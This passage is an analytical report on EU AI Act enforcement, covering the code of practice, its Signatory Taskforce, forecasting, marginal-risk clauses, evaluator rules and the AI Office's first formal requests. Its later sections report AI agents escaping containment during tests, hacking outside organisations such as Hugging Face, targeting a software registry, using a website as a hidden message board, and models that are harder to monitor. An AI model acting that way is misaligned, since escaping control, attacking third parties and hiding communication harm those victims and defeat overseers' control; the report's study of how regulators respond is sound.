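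The people who know least about an event tend to be the freest to discuss it in public. Academics may spend months arguing over a test because nobody at the AI firm could safely tell them that the firm had already abandoned it.

### When would a firm speak?

A simple model can show how these risks affect a firm's decision to speak. Let G be the value to the firm of learning what the rule requires. If the firm stays silent, it faces a penalty of F0 with probability p0. If it speaks to the regulator, it faces a penalty of F1 with probability p1. Speaking also carries an expected loss, L, from outsiders learning what the firm said, through lawsuits, leaks or bad publicity.

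Speaking is worth G − p1F1 − L to the firm, while silence is worth −p0F0. The firm does better by speaking if the first amount is larger, which gives the following condition:

**G + p0F0 − p1F1 > L**

A hypothetical developer has broken a testing rule. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of a €300 million fine, so its expected fine, p0F0, is €30 million. If it speaks, the regulator will be far more lenient but far more likely to act. The developer then has a 50% chance of a €60 million fine, so p1F1 is also €30 million and the expected fine doesn't affect its choice. If G is €10 million, the developer will speak only if L is below €10 million. It would therefore speak at L = €5 million but not at €25 million.

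In this example, cutting the fine by 80% is not enough to make the firm speak when L is €25 million. The regulator could change that by reducing F1 to less than €30 million or, without more leniency, by raising the chance of catching a silent firm from 10% to just over 15%. Legal protections that reduce L could have the same effect.

The model leaves out several factors. A firm rarely knows these probabilities, and it may weigh one ruinous loss more heavily than an average would. It can tell only part of the story, or wait for a competitor to speak first. If it stays silent, an employee may reveal the problem, and outsiders may judge the firm more harshly for having hidden it. The managers who decide may care more about their jobs or personal liability than about the company's total losses.

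If the law requires disclosure, the firm has to add the penalty for unlawful silence to p0F0, and a firm that takes the law seriously will not treat silence as an option. Developers already have to report certain serious incidents, so the model best fits cases in which the firm does not know whether it has to report.

The model also includes only the firm's losses. At L = €25 million, the invented developer would be €15 million worse off if it spoke. Suppose silence leaves a flaw in place with a 1% chance of doing €5 billion of harm to other people. The public's expected loss is then €50 million, but the firm has no financial reason to consider it unless a court or regulator is likely to make it pay.

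## How do the EU's AI Office and model developers work out what the code of practice requires?

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice promises to give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most advanced models. Signing therefore settles part of the decision about whether to share its reasoning, since officials will read much of it whether or not anything goes wrong. In return, the developer gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act and can join the group that discusses what the code means.

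### What a signature gives a developer

The Commission treats a signature as a statement that the developer intends to follow the code. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised that for signatories it would "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code". Officials can therefore start by asking whether a developer wrote the framework, ran the evaluations and hired the outside testers that the code describes. Without the code, they would have to ask the broader question of whether the developer had adequately assessed and reduced systemic risk.

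Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the code itself states. A harmonised standard would offer developers more protection, because a developer that meets one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. But the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that breaches the Act can argue for a smaller one.

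The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code also accepts that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. If a signatory had not finished everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would consider it to be acting in good faith and would help it to comply. The FAQ sets no end date for this leniency, but justifies it by the code's recent publication, in July 2025. A developer that relied on the same argument at the end of 2026 would have a weaker case.

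According to the FAQ, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. Signatories can withdraw at any time. A stricter code would therefore need fresh consent from the companies it covers, and some might refuse. The AI Office can issue guidance on the existing text without asking anyone to sign again, so interpretation is the quicker way to tighten or loosen the code.

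Signatories have some leverage in these discussions because they can leave the code, but they would then face more questions from the AI Office and more requests for access to their models.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a daily newsletter on EU digital law, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, so the number has probably fallen. The Commission warns that new names may take time to appear on its list, but such a delay would not explain a drop.

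The newsletter pointed to two gaps, Meta and the Chinese developers, and both remain absent from the Commission's list. They are not bound by the code, but the AI Act still applies to any general-purpose model they place on the EU market.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It can use the code to show that it meets the duties for models with systemic risk, but it has to find "alternative adequate means" of showing that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. According to the FAQ, a developer that opts out of a chapter loses the code's benefits for the duties in that chapter.

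| | Full signatory, such as Anthropic | xAI | Non-signatory, such as Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright duties | Can rely on the code | Has to show compliance by other means | Has to show compliance by other means |
| Safety duties for models with systemic risk | Can rely on the code | Can rely on the code | Has to show compliance by other means |
| Where the AI Office starts | Whether the company follows the code | The code on safety, the company's own explanation on the rest | The company's own explanation, for instance a comparison of its measures with the code |

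The group that interprets the safety rules is smaller than the list of signatories. The Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers whose models carry systemic risk. Others may sign it voluntarily and name the models they will apply it to. But for many smaller companies the code is mainly about documentation and copyright, so discussion of dangerous capabilities probably depends on a handful of large developers.

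### The rules of the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026 and published its rules of procedure (the Vademecum) with a list of members. Membership is voluntary for signatories, according to *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most signatories joined. The taskforce meets at least once a year, when the AI Office calls a meeting or members ask for one.

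Members discuss how to apply the code's commitments and exchange views on new technology. They may also gather research and hear from independent experts and other outsiders. Werner adds that the AI Office can use the meetings to tell members what it expects of them. None of these functions includes the power to make decisions. If members and the AI Office disagree about a clause, the AI Office can apply its own reading, and a developer that objects would have to contest that reading in an enforcement case.

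The Taskforce may also comment on draft guidance, but this does not replace the AI Office's formal public consultations. A member can therefore comment twice, first in the Taskforce and then in the public consultation. The first comments may have more influence, because officials find it easier to change a text before they publish it.

The AI Office has promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. This limit is hard to avoid if members are to describe real tests and models. But the members are also competitors, and a company may worry less about what the public learns than about what the other members learn. A developer with a serious problem would probably raise it with the AI Office alone.

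Competition law gives members another reason to hold back. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and competitors can break it by sharing commercially sensitive plans, even in a meeting chaired by an official. Members therefore take a risk if they tell one another when their next models will be ready, and one of the code's duties concerns that timing.

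Werner notes that the AI Office followed the model of the Permanent Taskforce under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. Both that code and the AI code of practice began as voluntary texts, and each now helps companies show that they comply with a binding law.

### Four meetings in 2026

The Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, three days before the AI Office announced it. It met again on 13 March, 27 March and 17 July. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August, so at all four meetings members could ask what a clause meant before a misreading could lead to a fine.

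CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the AI Office began the July meeting with post-market monitoring, the duty to keep watching a model after its release. Officials explained how a developer could analyse how people use a model and include the results in its assessment of systemic risk. On this reading, tests before release are not enough alone, because users may find uses that the testers never tried.

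The AI Office has not said publicly how much monitoring developers must do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can study the requests it receives, subject to privacy law, but one that lets people download the model's weights can't see most of what they do with the model. It would have to rely on reports from deployers, public forums and outside researchers, and the AI Office would have to judge whether that was adequate.

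The copyright discussion was much more concrete. Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter concerns web crawlers, which collect pages for training, and robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers, how these respond to robots.txt, and what else they do to respect a copyright holder's refusal. A second summary, CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, adds that copyright holders must have a way to receive automatic notice when this information changes. The code suggests a web feed. An official can check within minutes whether a company has one, which leaves little to interpret.

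The meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, on which the AI Office took a firmer position. It ended with an update on other work under the code and a discussion of how to organise future meetings.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

The code's forecasting requirement shows how much work it can take to apply a clause. Each signatory's safety framework must estimate when the developer can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

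A developer might sort its models into three tiers by how much they can help with cyberattacks. Its best model is in the second tier, and it estimates a 30% chance of having a third-tier model within six months and an 80% chance within eighteen. Its framework says that a third-tier model needs much stronger protection against theft, which its engineers expect to take nine months to build. The developer therefore has to start on the new defences immediately or accept that it may finish a model it cannot yet safely use. It would have had no reason to start if it had forecast only that the next tier was "some years away".

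The estimate is hard to check because the developer knows how much computing power it has reserved and how its latest experiments have gone, while an official sees only the explanation in the framework. A company might also prefer a late date to postpone expensive work, or an early one to impress investors.

The Taskforce discussed a proposal to pool and anonymise developers' forecasts. This would fit the code, which allows signatories to take account of aggregate forecasts and surveys that they produce with other developers. The AI Office could then compare each developer's estimate with the pooled figure. If most developers expected to pass a comparable level within a year and one expected to take five years, officials could ask that developer why.

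Signatories wanted to know how often they would have to forecast, and how taking part would relate to compliance. On frequency, the code sets only a minimum, through the yearly review of each framework, and a year can be a long time in AI development. Updating forecasts more often would make them more accurate and would also reveal more about each company's plans.

The code lets a developer take account of a pooled forecast but still requires justified estimates for its own models, so contributing a number to the pool would probably not be enough to comply. A wrong forecast would not necessarily break the rule, because the code requires reasonable foresight rather than accuracy. The AI Office still has to say how wrong an estimate can be before it counts as unreasonable.

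Anonymity would be difficult to guarantee with so few companies. Suppose five developers expect to pass the next tier in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 30 months, and the pool publishes only the average, 15. The slowest developer can multiply 15 by five, subtract its own 30 and divide by four to learn that its rivals expect to pass the tier in 11.25 months on average, which is commercially valuable information. With two contributors, each could work out the other's answer exactly. Publishing a broad range would reveal less. The AI Office could also keep the figures to itself, but then developers could not use the pool to improve their own estimates.

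Each developer also defines its own tiers, so five companies that forecast the date of their "next tier" may be forecasting five different events. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms depend partly on developers' own criteria, which are hard to compare. A useful pool of forecasts would need a common question, such as when a model will first be able to carry out a specified attack without human help. If the AI Office wrote that question, it would also move towards common tiers.

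Pooling might make the forecasts worse. A developer unsure of what the AI Office will accept has a reason to keep its forecast close to the pooled one, so after a few rounds the forecasts could agree because the companies had read one another's answers.

### The debate over marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer take account of what rivals' models already make possible. Suppose a competitor releases a model with weak safeguards that can help someone plan a serious cyberattack. A second developer has a similar model, but its framework requires it to hold the model back until the safeguards are better. Under a marginal-risk clause, the second developer could argue that attackers already have what they need, so its own release would add little danger.

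OpenAI included a clause of this kind in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a post on a website that collects criticisms of AI, criticizes the clause as a way to lower the bar if a rival ships first.

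The argument for such clauses has some merit. A developer that holds back a model after the same ability has become freely available may protect nobody, and it may lose customers to a less careful company. If that company has let people download its model's weights, no one can take the model back. Some new abilities may also help defenders, such as security teams facing attackers who already have a powerful model.

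Every developer can use the same argument, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the first unsafe release creates a 2% chance of a disaster in a given year, and each similar release adds 0.2 percentage points. Ten more developers could each correctly say that their contribution was small, but together they would double the risk to 4%. The next group would then measure its contribution against that higher level.

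A developer may also be mistaken about a competitor's safeguards. It can test the competitor's public model, but it can't see the monitoring behind the model or the customers the competitor has turned away. It also has a commercial reason to conclude that the safeguards are weak.

The code's wording can support either side. Signatories have to decide whether the systemic risks "stemming from" a model are acceptable. A developer could argue that a danger does not stem from its model if it would exist anyway. An official could reply that if someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the harm stems from that model, even if the attacker could have used something else. The official's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because under the developer's reading, a company's duties would shrink each time a competitor ignored its own.

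CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This rules out treating a competitor's release as a routine reason to relax safety measures, but it adds two more terms that need defining. The AI Office could narrow them by asking for evidence that the rival's model is available to attackers, or by requiring developers to notify it before relying on a clause.

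The AI Office could also ask whether the rival's model can still be withdrawn. The Commission can now restrict an unsafe model's access to the EU market. If the rival runs the model on its own servers, the Commission can act against the first unsafe release, and the second developer has less of an excuse to follow. The marginal-risk argument is strongest for downloadable weights because no regulator can recall them.

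### Who may test a model

The code requires developers to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the other, which is for a developer that is unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. If the AI Office sets a low standard for "qualified", poor evaluators will pass, but if the standard is very high, developers may truthfully report that they could find nobody and release the model without an outside test.

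The AI Office put its own proposal to experts at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, two days before the Taskforce's fourth meeting. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that the Commission selected 20 organisations after a public call, and that experts from 19 took part. The Commission chose the organisations for their experience with high-quality evaluations and the quality of their thinking on AI governance.

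Officials want to develop a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and to publish at least parts of it. An evaluator should know the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, and be able to test a model for systemic risk. The developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator.

The participants generally welcomed the proposal, but they raised questions and concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is difficult because developers often pay for the tests. A small evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer may understand that company's models very well but be unable to risk losing its business over a disagreement. A strict limit on income from any one client would protect independence, but it could exclude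 young organisations that have only one or two clients.

The AI Office answered some points at the workshop and others in a report it published on 21 October. The report gives the office's current views, which it has reserved the right to change as the science of evaluation develops. Until those views change, a developer choosing an evaluator has a better idea of what officials will look for.

The AI Office invited organisations with a record of evaluations to comment on who should count as a good evaluator. These organisations had a stake in the answer and may prefer criteria that reward a long record. Their advice could still be right, and few others would have known enough to give it, but their stake is a reason for the AI Office to explain how newcomers can qualify.

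A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will consider evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, experts will discuss what these "embedded" evaluators should be allowed to see, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. The call also asks who should grade them and suggests a regulator such as the AI Office as one possibility. Participants will submit written proposals, then comment on the AI Office's combined version before the meeting.

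### Interpretations in writing

Published analysis, as well as meetings, can settle what a clause means. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The analysis identifies four responsibilities that a developer has to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works.

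The analysis starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then moves to the surrounding text and related law, and finally to the purpose of the clause. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality (a duty should go no further than its purpose requires) and *effet utile* (a reading should give the law practical effect). The report compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into priorities and a checklist.

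A court could still disagree with this interpretation. But a newcomer can read the reasoning and challenge it, which is much harder with a view that officials expressed in a closed meeting. Lawyers should also find this way of interpreting the code more familiar than relying on an official's general sense of what the rule is for. The risk is that companies will complete the checklist and stop thinking about the purpose.

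Developers can publish their interpretations too. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. Such explanations let outsiders compare a company's interpretation with the text. They may also influence other companies, especially if the AI Office doesn't object and other companies take its silence for approval.

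### What the summaries leave out, and who is not in the room

CADE's two accounts of the July meeting don't name any companies, though they include a general reference by the AI Office to signatories. They report that participants discussed marginal-risk clauses, but not which developers defended the clauses, what examples they gave or whether anyone changed their mind. The accounts also don't define "exceptional circumstances". If officials defined the term in the meeting, members know something about the code that other developers don't.

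Small differences between summaries can also matter. One of CADE's versions describes marginal-risk clauses as covering a decision to advance a model's capabilities after a competitor deploys an unsafe system. The other describes a change in the developer's "safety approach". A company could build a more capable model or weaken its safeguards without doing both. An outsider would need the clause itself or a fuller record to know which of these the AI Office had restricted.

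Companies that have not signed the code have no seat in the Taskforce, but its discussions affect them. Meta may have to compare its own measures with the code, whose practical meaning its competitors helped to settle. Meta is partly responsible for its exclusion because it chose not to sign. A start-up that did not exist in early 2026 could not have signed then, although it can sign now and ask to join.

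Deployers, independent researchers and civil-society groups can join the Taskforce only if they also develop models and sign the code. Taskforce members and the AI Office decide when to invite outside views. These groups might raise different questions. A hospital would want to know how quickly a developer must tell it about a fault, and a privacy group might ask how closely developers may watch users as part of post-market monitoring.

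The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum to represent a wider range of interests, but it started late. On 29 April 2026, 35 civil-society organisations and researchers complained about the delay in a letter to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office (*The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups). They wrote that applications had closed the previous September and that the AI Office had still not announced the members or a first meeting, according to the text published by ECNL (2026), a group that works on the law affecting non-profit organisations. The Taskforce had met three times by then. The delay was more awkward because some groups had already complained that industry had privileged access when experts drafted the code (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025).

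The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company, and heard from the AI Office about enforcement. They considered AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, two days later the Forum's non-commercial co-chair and the chair of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, described their work to the member states.

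Members of the Forum could ask the AI Office to explain the interpretations it gives to signatories, and could comment on them before they become established practice. They would need more detailed summaries to do this well. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices that developers make, such as what they count as safe, what result they treat as conclusive and when they stop testing. Developers would remain free to choose, but outsiders could see where their choices differed. The taxonomy would also help the AI Office frame its questions, including its formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office began sending these to developers on 24 August.

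## What happens when EU regulators move from dialogue to formal demands?

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office used its formal powers under the AI Act for the first time. Until that month, a developer that ignored a question from officials risked little more than losing the officials' goodwill. A developer that receives a formal request has a legal duty to answer, and the Commission can fine it if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

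### From a conversation to a fine

The Act sets out three formal steps that can come before a fine: a request for information, a request for access to a model, and a request that the developer change what it does. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before making any of these requests, but it doesn't have to, and the developer has no right to insist on one.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What follows for the developer |
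|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it wants the documents that the Act makes developers keep, or needs other information to assess compliance | It has to answer by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk in the EU | It has to give access to the model |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | It has to change its practices, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
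| Fine (Article 101) | When it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to cooperate | It pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a bad answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

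If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission ask for access to the model through technical means "including source code". Under the Act, the structured dialogue for this step is meant to gather information about the developer's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing such risks. A good explanation might persuade officials that they don't need access to the model.

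*Article 93* allows the European Commission to make three kinds of request. It can tell a developer to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the text expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for better safeguards but not before it asks for a recall. A court would probably expect strong evidence that a recall was necessary.

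The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is the same for breaking a safety duty and for obstructing the officials who check it, so a developer with adequate safeguards could still face a large fine for a misleading answer.

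### How a developer's offer becomes binding

Suppose officials conclude that a model gives hackers too much help and plan to ask for restrictions. In a structured dialogue, the developer offers to limit the model's most dangerous functions to customers it has vetted and to have outside testers check those limits every three months. The Commission can adopt a decision that makes these promises binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

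The developer avoids a finding that it broke the law and keeps some control over the remedy. The Commission gets enforceable safeguards sooner than it would after a contested case. But other developers learn less about the rule, because even a public decision shows them only what one company promised, not whether its earlier safeguards were inadequate.

This procedure applies only to models with systemic risk, and only to promises to reduce that risk made during the dialogue that precedes a request for measures. A promise that a developer makes while discussing a request for information does not become binding this way.

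The Commission has used similar decisions for years in competition law. In 2009 it made binding a promise by Microsoft to offer Windows users a choice of web browser. Microsoft left the choice screen out of a later version for more than a year, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. Competition law expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not list such a breach as a ground for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to argue that the broken promise was itself an infringement of the Act, or a failure to carry out a requested measure. Under competition law, the Commission must also publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments. Article 93 has no such requirement, so a rival or a civil-society group might have no chance to object.

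### The enforcement pyramid

The Act's sequence resembles the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. At the base, where most cases end, a regulator tries to persuade firms to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence.

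Ayres and Braithwaite observed that firms have mixed motives. Some managers want to obey the law, others calculate whether obeying it pays, and one firm may employ both. Punishing every breach is expensive and teaches well-meaning firms to hide information and fight, while relying only on persuasion lets calculating firms exploit the regulator. They therefore advised regulators to begin with persuasion, become tougher if the firm does not cooperate, and return to persuasion when it does.

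On this view, severe penalties make gentle treatment possible, because a firm that knows the regulator can hurt it has a reason to listen. Intermediate penalties matter too, because firms may guess that a regulator will never dare to use a ban if it has no other penalty. If a ban would cost a developer €5 billion but the developer thinks one is only 0.1% likely, its expected loss is €5 million. A €100 million fine that it thinks is 20% likely has an expected loss of €20 million, so the smaller penalty gives it four times the financial incentive to comply.

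The AI Act has persuasion at the bottom and exclusion from the EU market near the top, but its middle steps, requests for information and evaluations, mainly help officials find out what happened. A developer may experience them as a punishment, since they take time and attract publicity, but they don't establish that it did anything wrong. The Act also allows the Commission to start with a formal request if it has no confidence in dialogue. The theory depends on firms believing that the regulator will go further if they resist, and a new agency has had little opportunity to show that it will.

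### From cooperation to questions in 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the Act, calls the AI Office's approach during this period "very cooperative". The firm saw this first-hand, but companies it doesn't represent may have had a different experience.

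The AI Office sent the first letters three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler thinks undersold them. The letters showed that the AI Office expected developers to have worked out whether their models were covered, written the necessary documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

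Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers of the most advanced models prevented people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions.

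Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. This is some evidence that informal cooperation can spare a company a formal demand. She did not name those companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they had better safeguards or had only talked more with the Commission.

Euractiv reports that if a developer does not reply to a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the developer then risks a fine if it still does not answer. EU competition law works similarly. A company can decline to answer a "simple request" without being fined, although it can be liable for a misleading answer. If the Commission issues a formal decision, the company must respond.

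In October the questions became more closely tied to particular failures. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the requests covered security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews.

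It is unclear whether Euronews was describing a new round of letters or the August ones. In Dublin on the day of the report, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and model monitoring, the same subjects she had given Euractiv in August. The November questions clearly went further. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

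### Who told the Commission?

The Hugging Face attack began when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. Sources disagree on whether the Commission learned of it from a notification by OpenAI or from the company's blog. Several report a notification. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) states that OpenAI notified EU authorities. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office.

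OpenAI therefore did notify the office, but these accounts do not show whether an official had already read the blog. Which came first makes little difference to the legal duty, because a developer has to report a serious incident "without undue delay" even if officials have heard about it elsewhere.

OpenAI did not report every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had not formally reported an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI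 also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be, so a narrow reading is possible. The November request covers all breaches of containment, which lets the AI Office see incidents that a developer left out because it did not consider them serious.

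### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Euronews reported that legal experts contest the Commission's power to investigate, because the incidents took place during testing, before the models were on the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the two positions in the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

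Article 2(8) gives Scannell a strong starting point. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. To bring an escaped model within the Act, the Commission would need to show that the company had placed it on the market or put it into service. Scannell calls treating an escape as a way of putting an agent into service "a bit of a stretch". The definition of putting into service supports him, since it refers to supplying a system for its "intended purpose", and attacking another company is not the intended purpose of a test model.

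The Commission can point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article on a health management website, explains. But the Act uses that phrase for a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory that gathers data and checks whether a system complies. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a live company is acting in the real world, but it does not fit that description well.

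*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act can apply to a system even if its developer uses it only internally. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, and wrote before the 2026 incidents. The argument starts from Article 3(11), under which a company puts a system into service if it supplies it for its "own use in the Union". It then relies on Recital 97, under which a developer that builds its own general-purpose model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. Finally, the paper reads Article 2(8) as exempting only what the developer did before it began using the system internally.

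On that reading, a model that employees already use for their work does not regain the exemption just because it is also being tested. The argument is less useful to the Commission if the developer used the model only for testing or only outside the EU. Pistillo also accepts that the scope of Article 2(8) is unclear and that it is unsettled whether the Act covers internal use at all. Developers could also cite Recital 97, which excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

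A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo contrasts this with research aimed at a product. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which treats scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. A model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw to study its behavior might qualify. A company testing its next commercial model would find it harder to claim a solely scientific purpose, and would have to rely on Article 2(8) instead.

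The virus comparison is a good argument for regulating escapes, but a weaker argument that the Act already covers them. Article 2 does not say that the Act applies to any test that affects the EU market. It does cover foreign systems whose output is "used in the Union", and the Commission could argue that this includes an attack affecting European customers. A developer would reply that the victim of an attack does not use its output, and that this clause applies to AI systems while the systemic-risk duties apply to models.

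The Commission's safer argument is that an escape in a laboratory could be evidence that the same company manages the risks of its released models badly, even if the escape itself was not a breach. This argument doesn't require the Commission to regulate the test directly. Pistillo quotes the code of practice, under which developers assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code and have models on the market, and Article 91 lets officials ask for whatever they need to assess a developer's compliance. The November questions about risk assessment and safety practices fit this approach. A fine for the escape would face much stronger legal objections.

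Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes one of the two models that escaped as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market by the time of the test, the exemption for testing before release would protect the company much less, which could simplify the case. OpenAI's notification does not settle whether the Act applies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can file a report as a precaution and still argue that the Act does not apply. Bastians and Herbosch think that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

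The Court of Justice makes the final decision. If the Commission fined OpenAI, it could challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law, which could take years. The Commission could publish guidelines sooner, but they would not bind the judges. Legislators could amend the Act to cover internal use expressly, as California did in SB 53. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe. If the two developers simply answer the questions, the Commission's reading will probably prevail in practice.

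A developer that successfully claims the research exemption is still not free to attack other companies. Recital 25, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says researchers should follow ethical and professional standards and obey other applicable EU law.

### What formal demands do to candour

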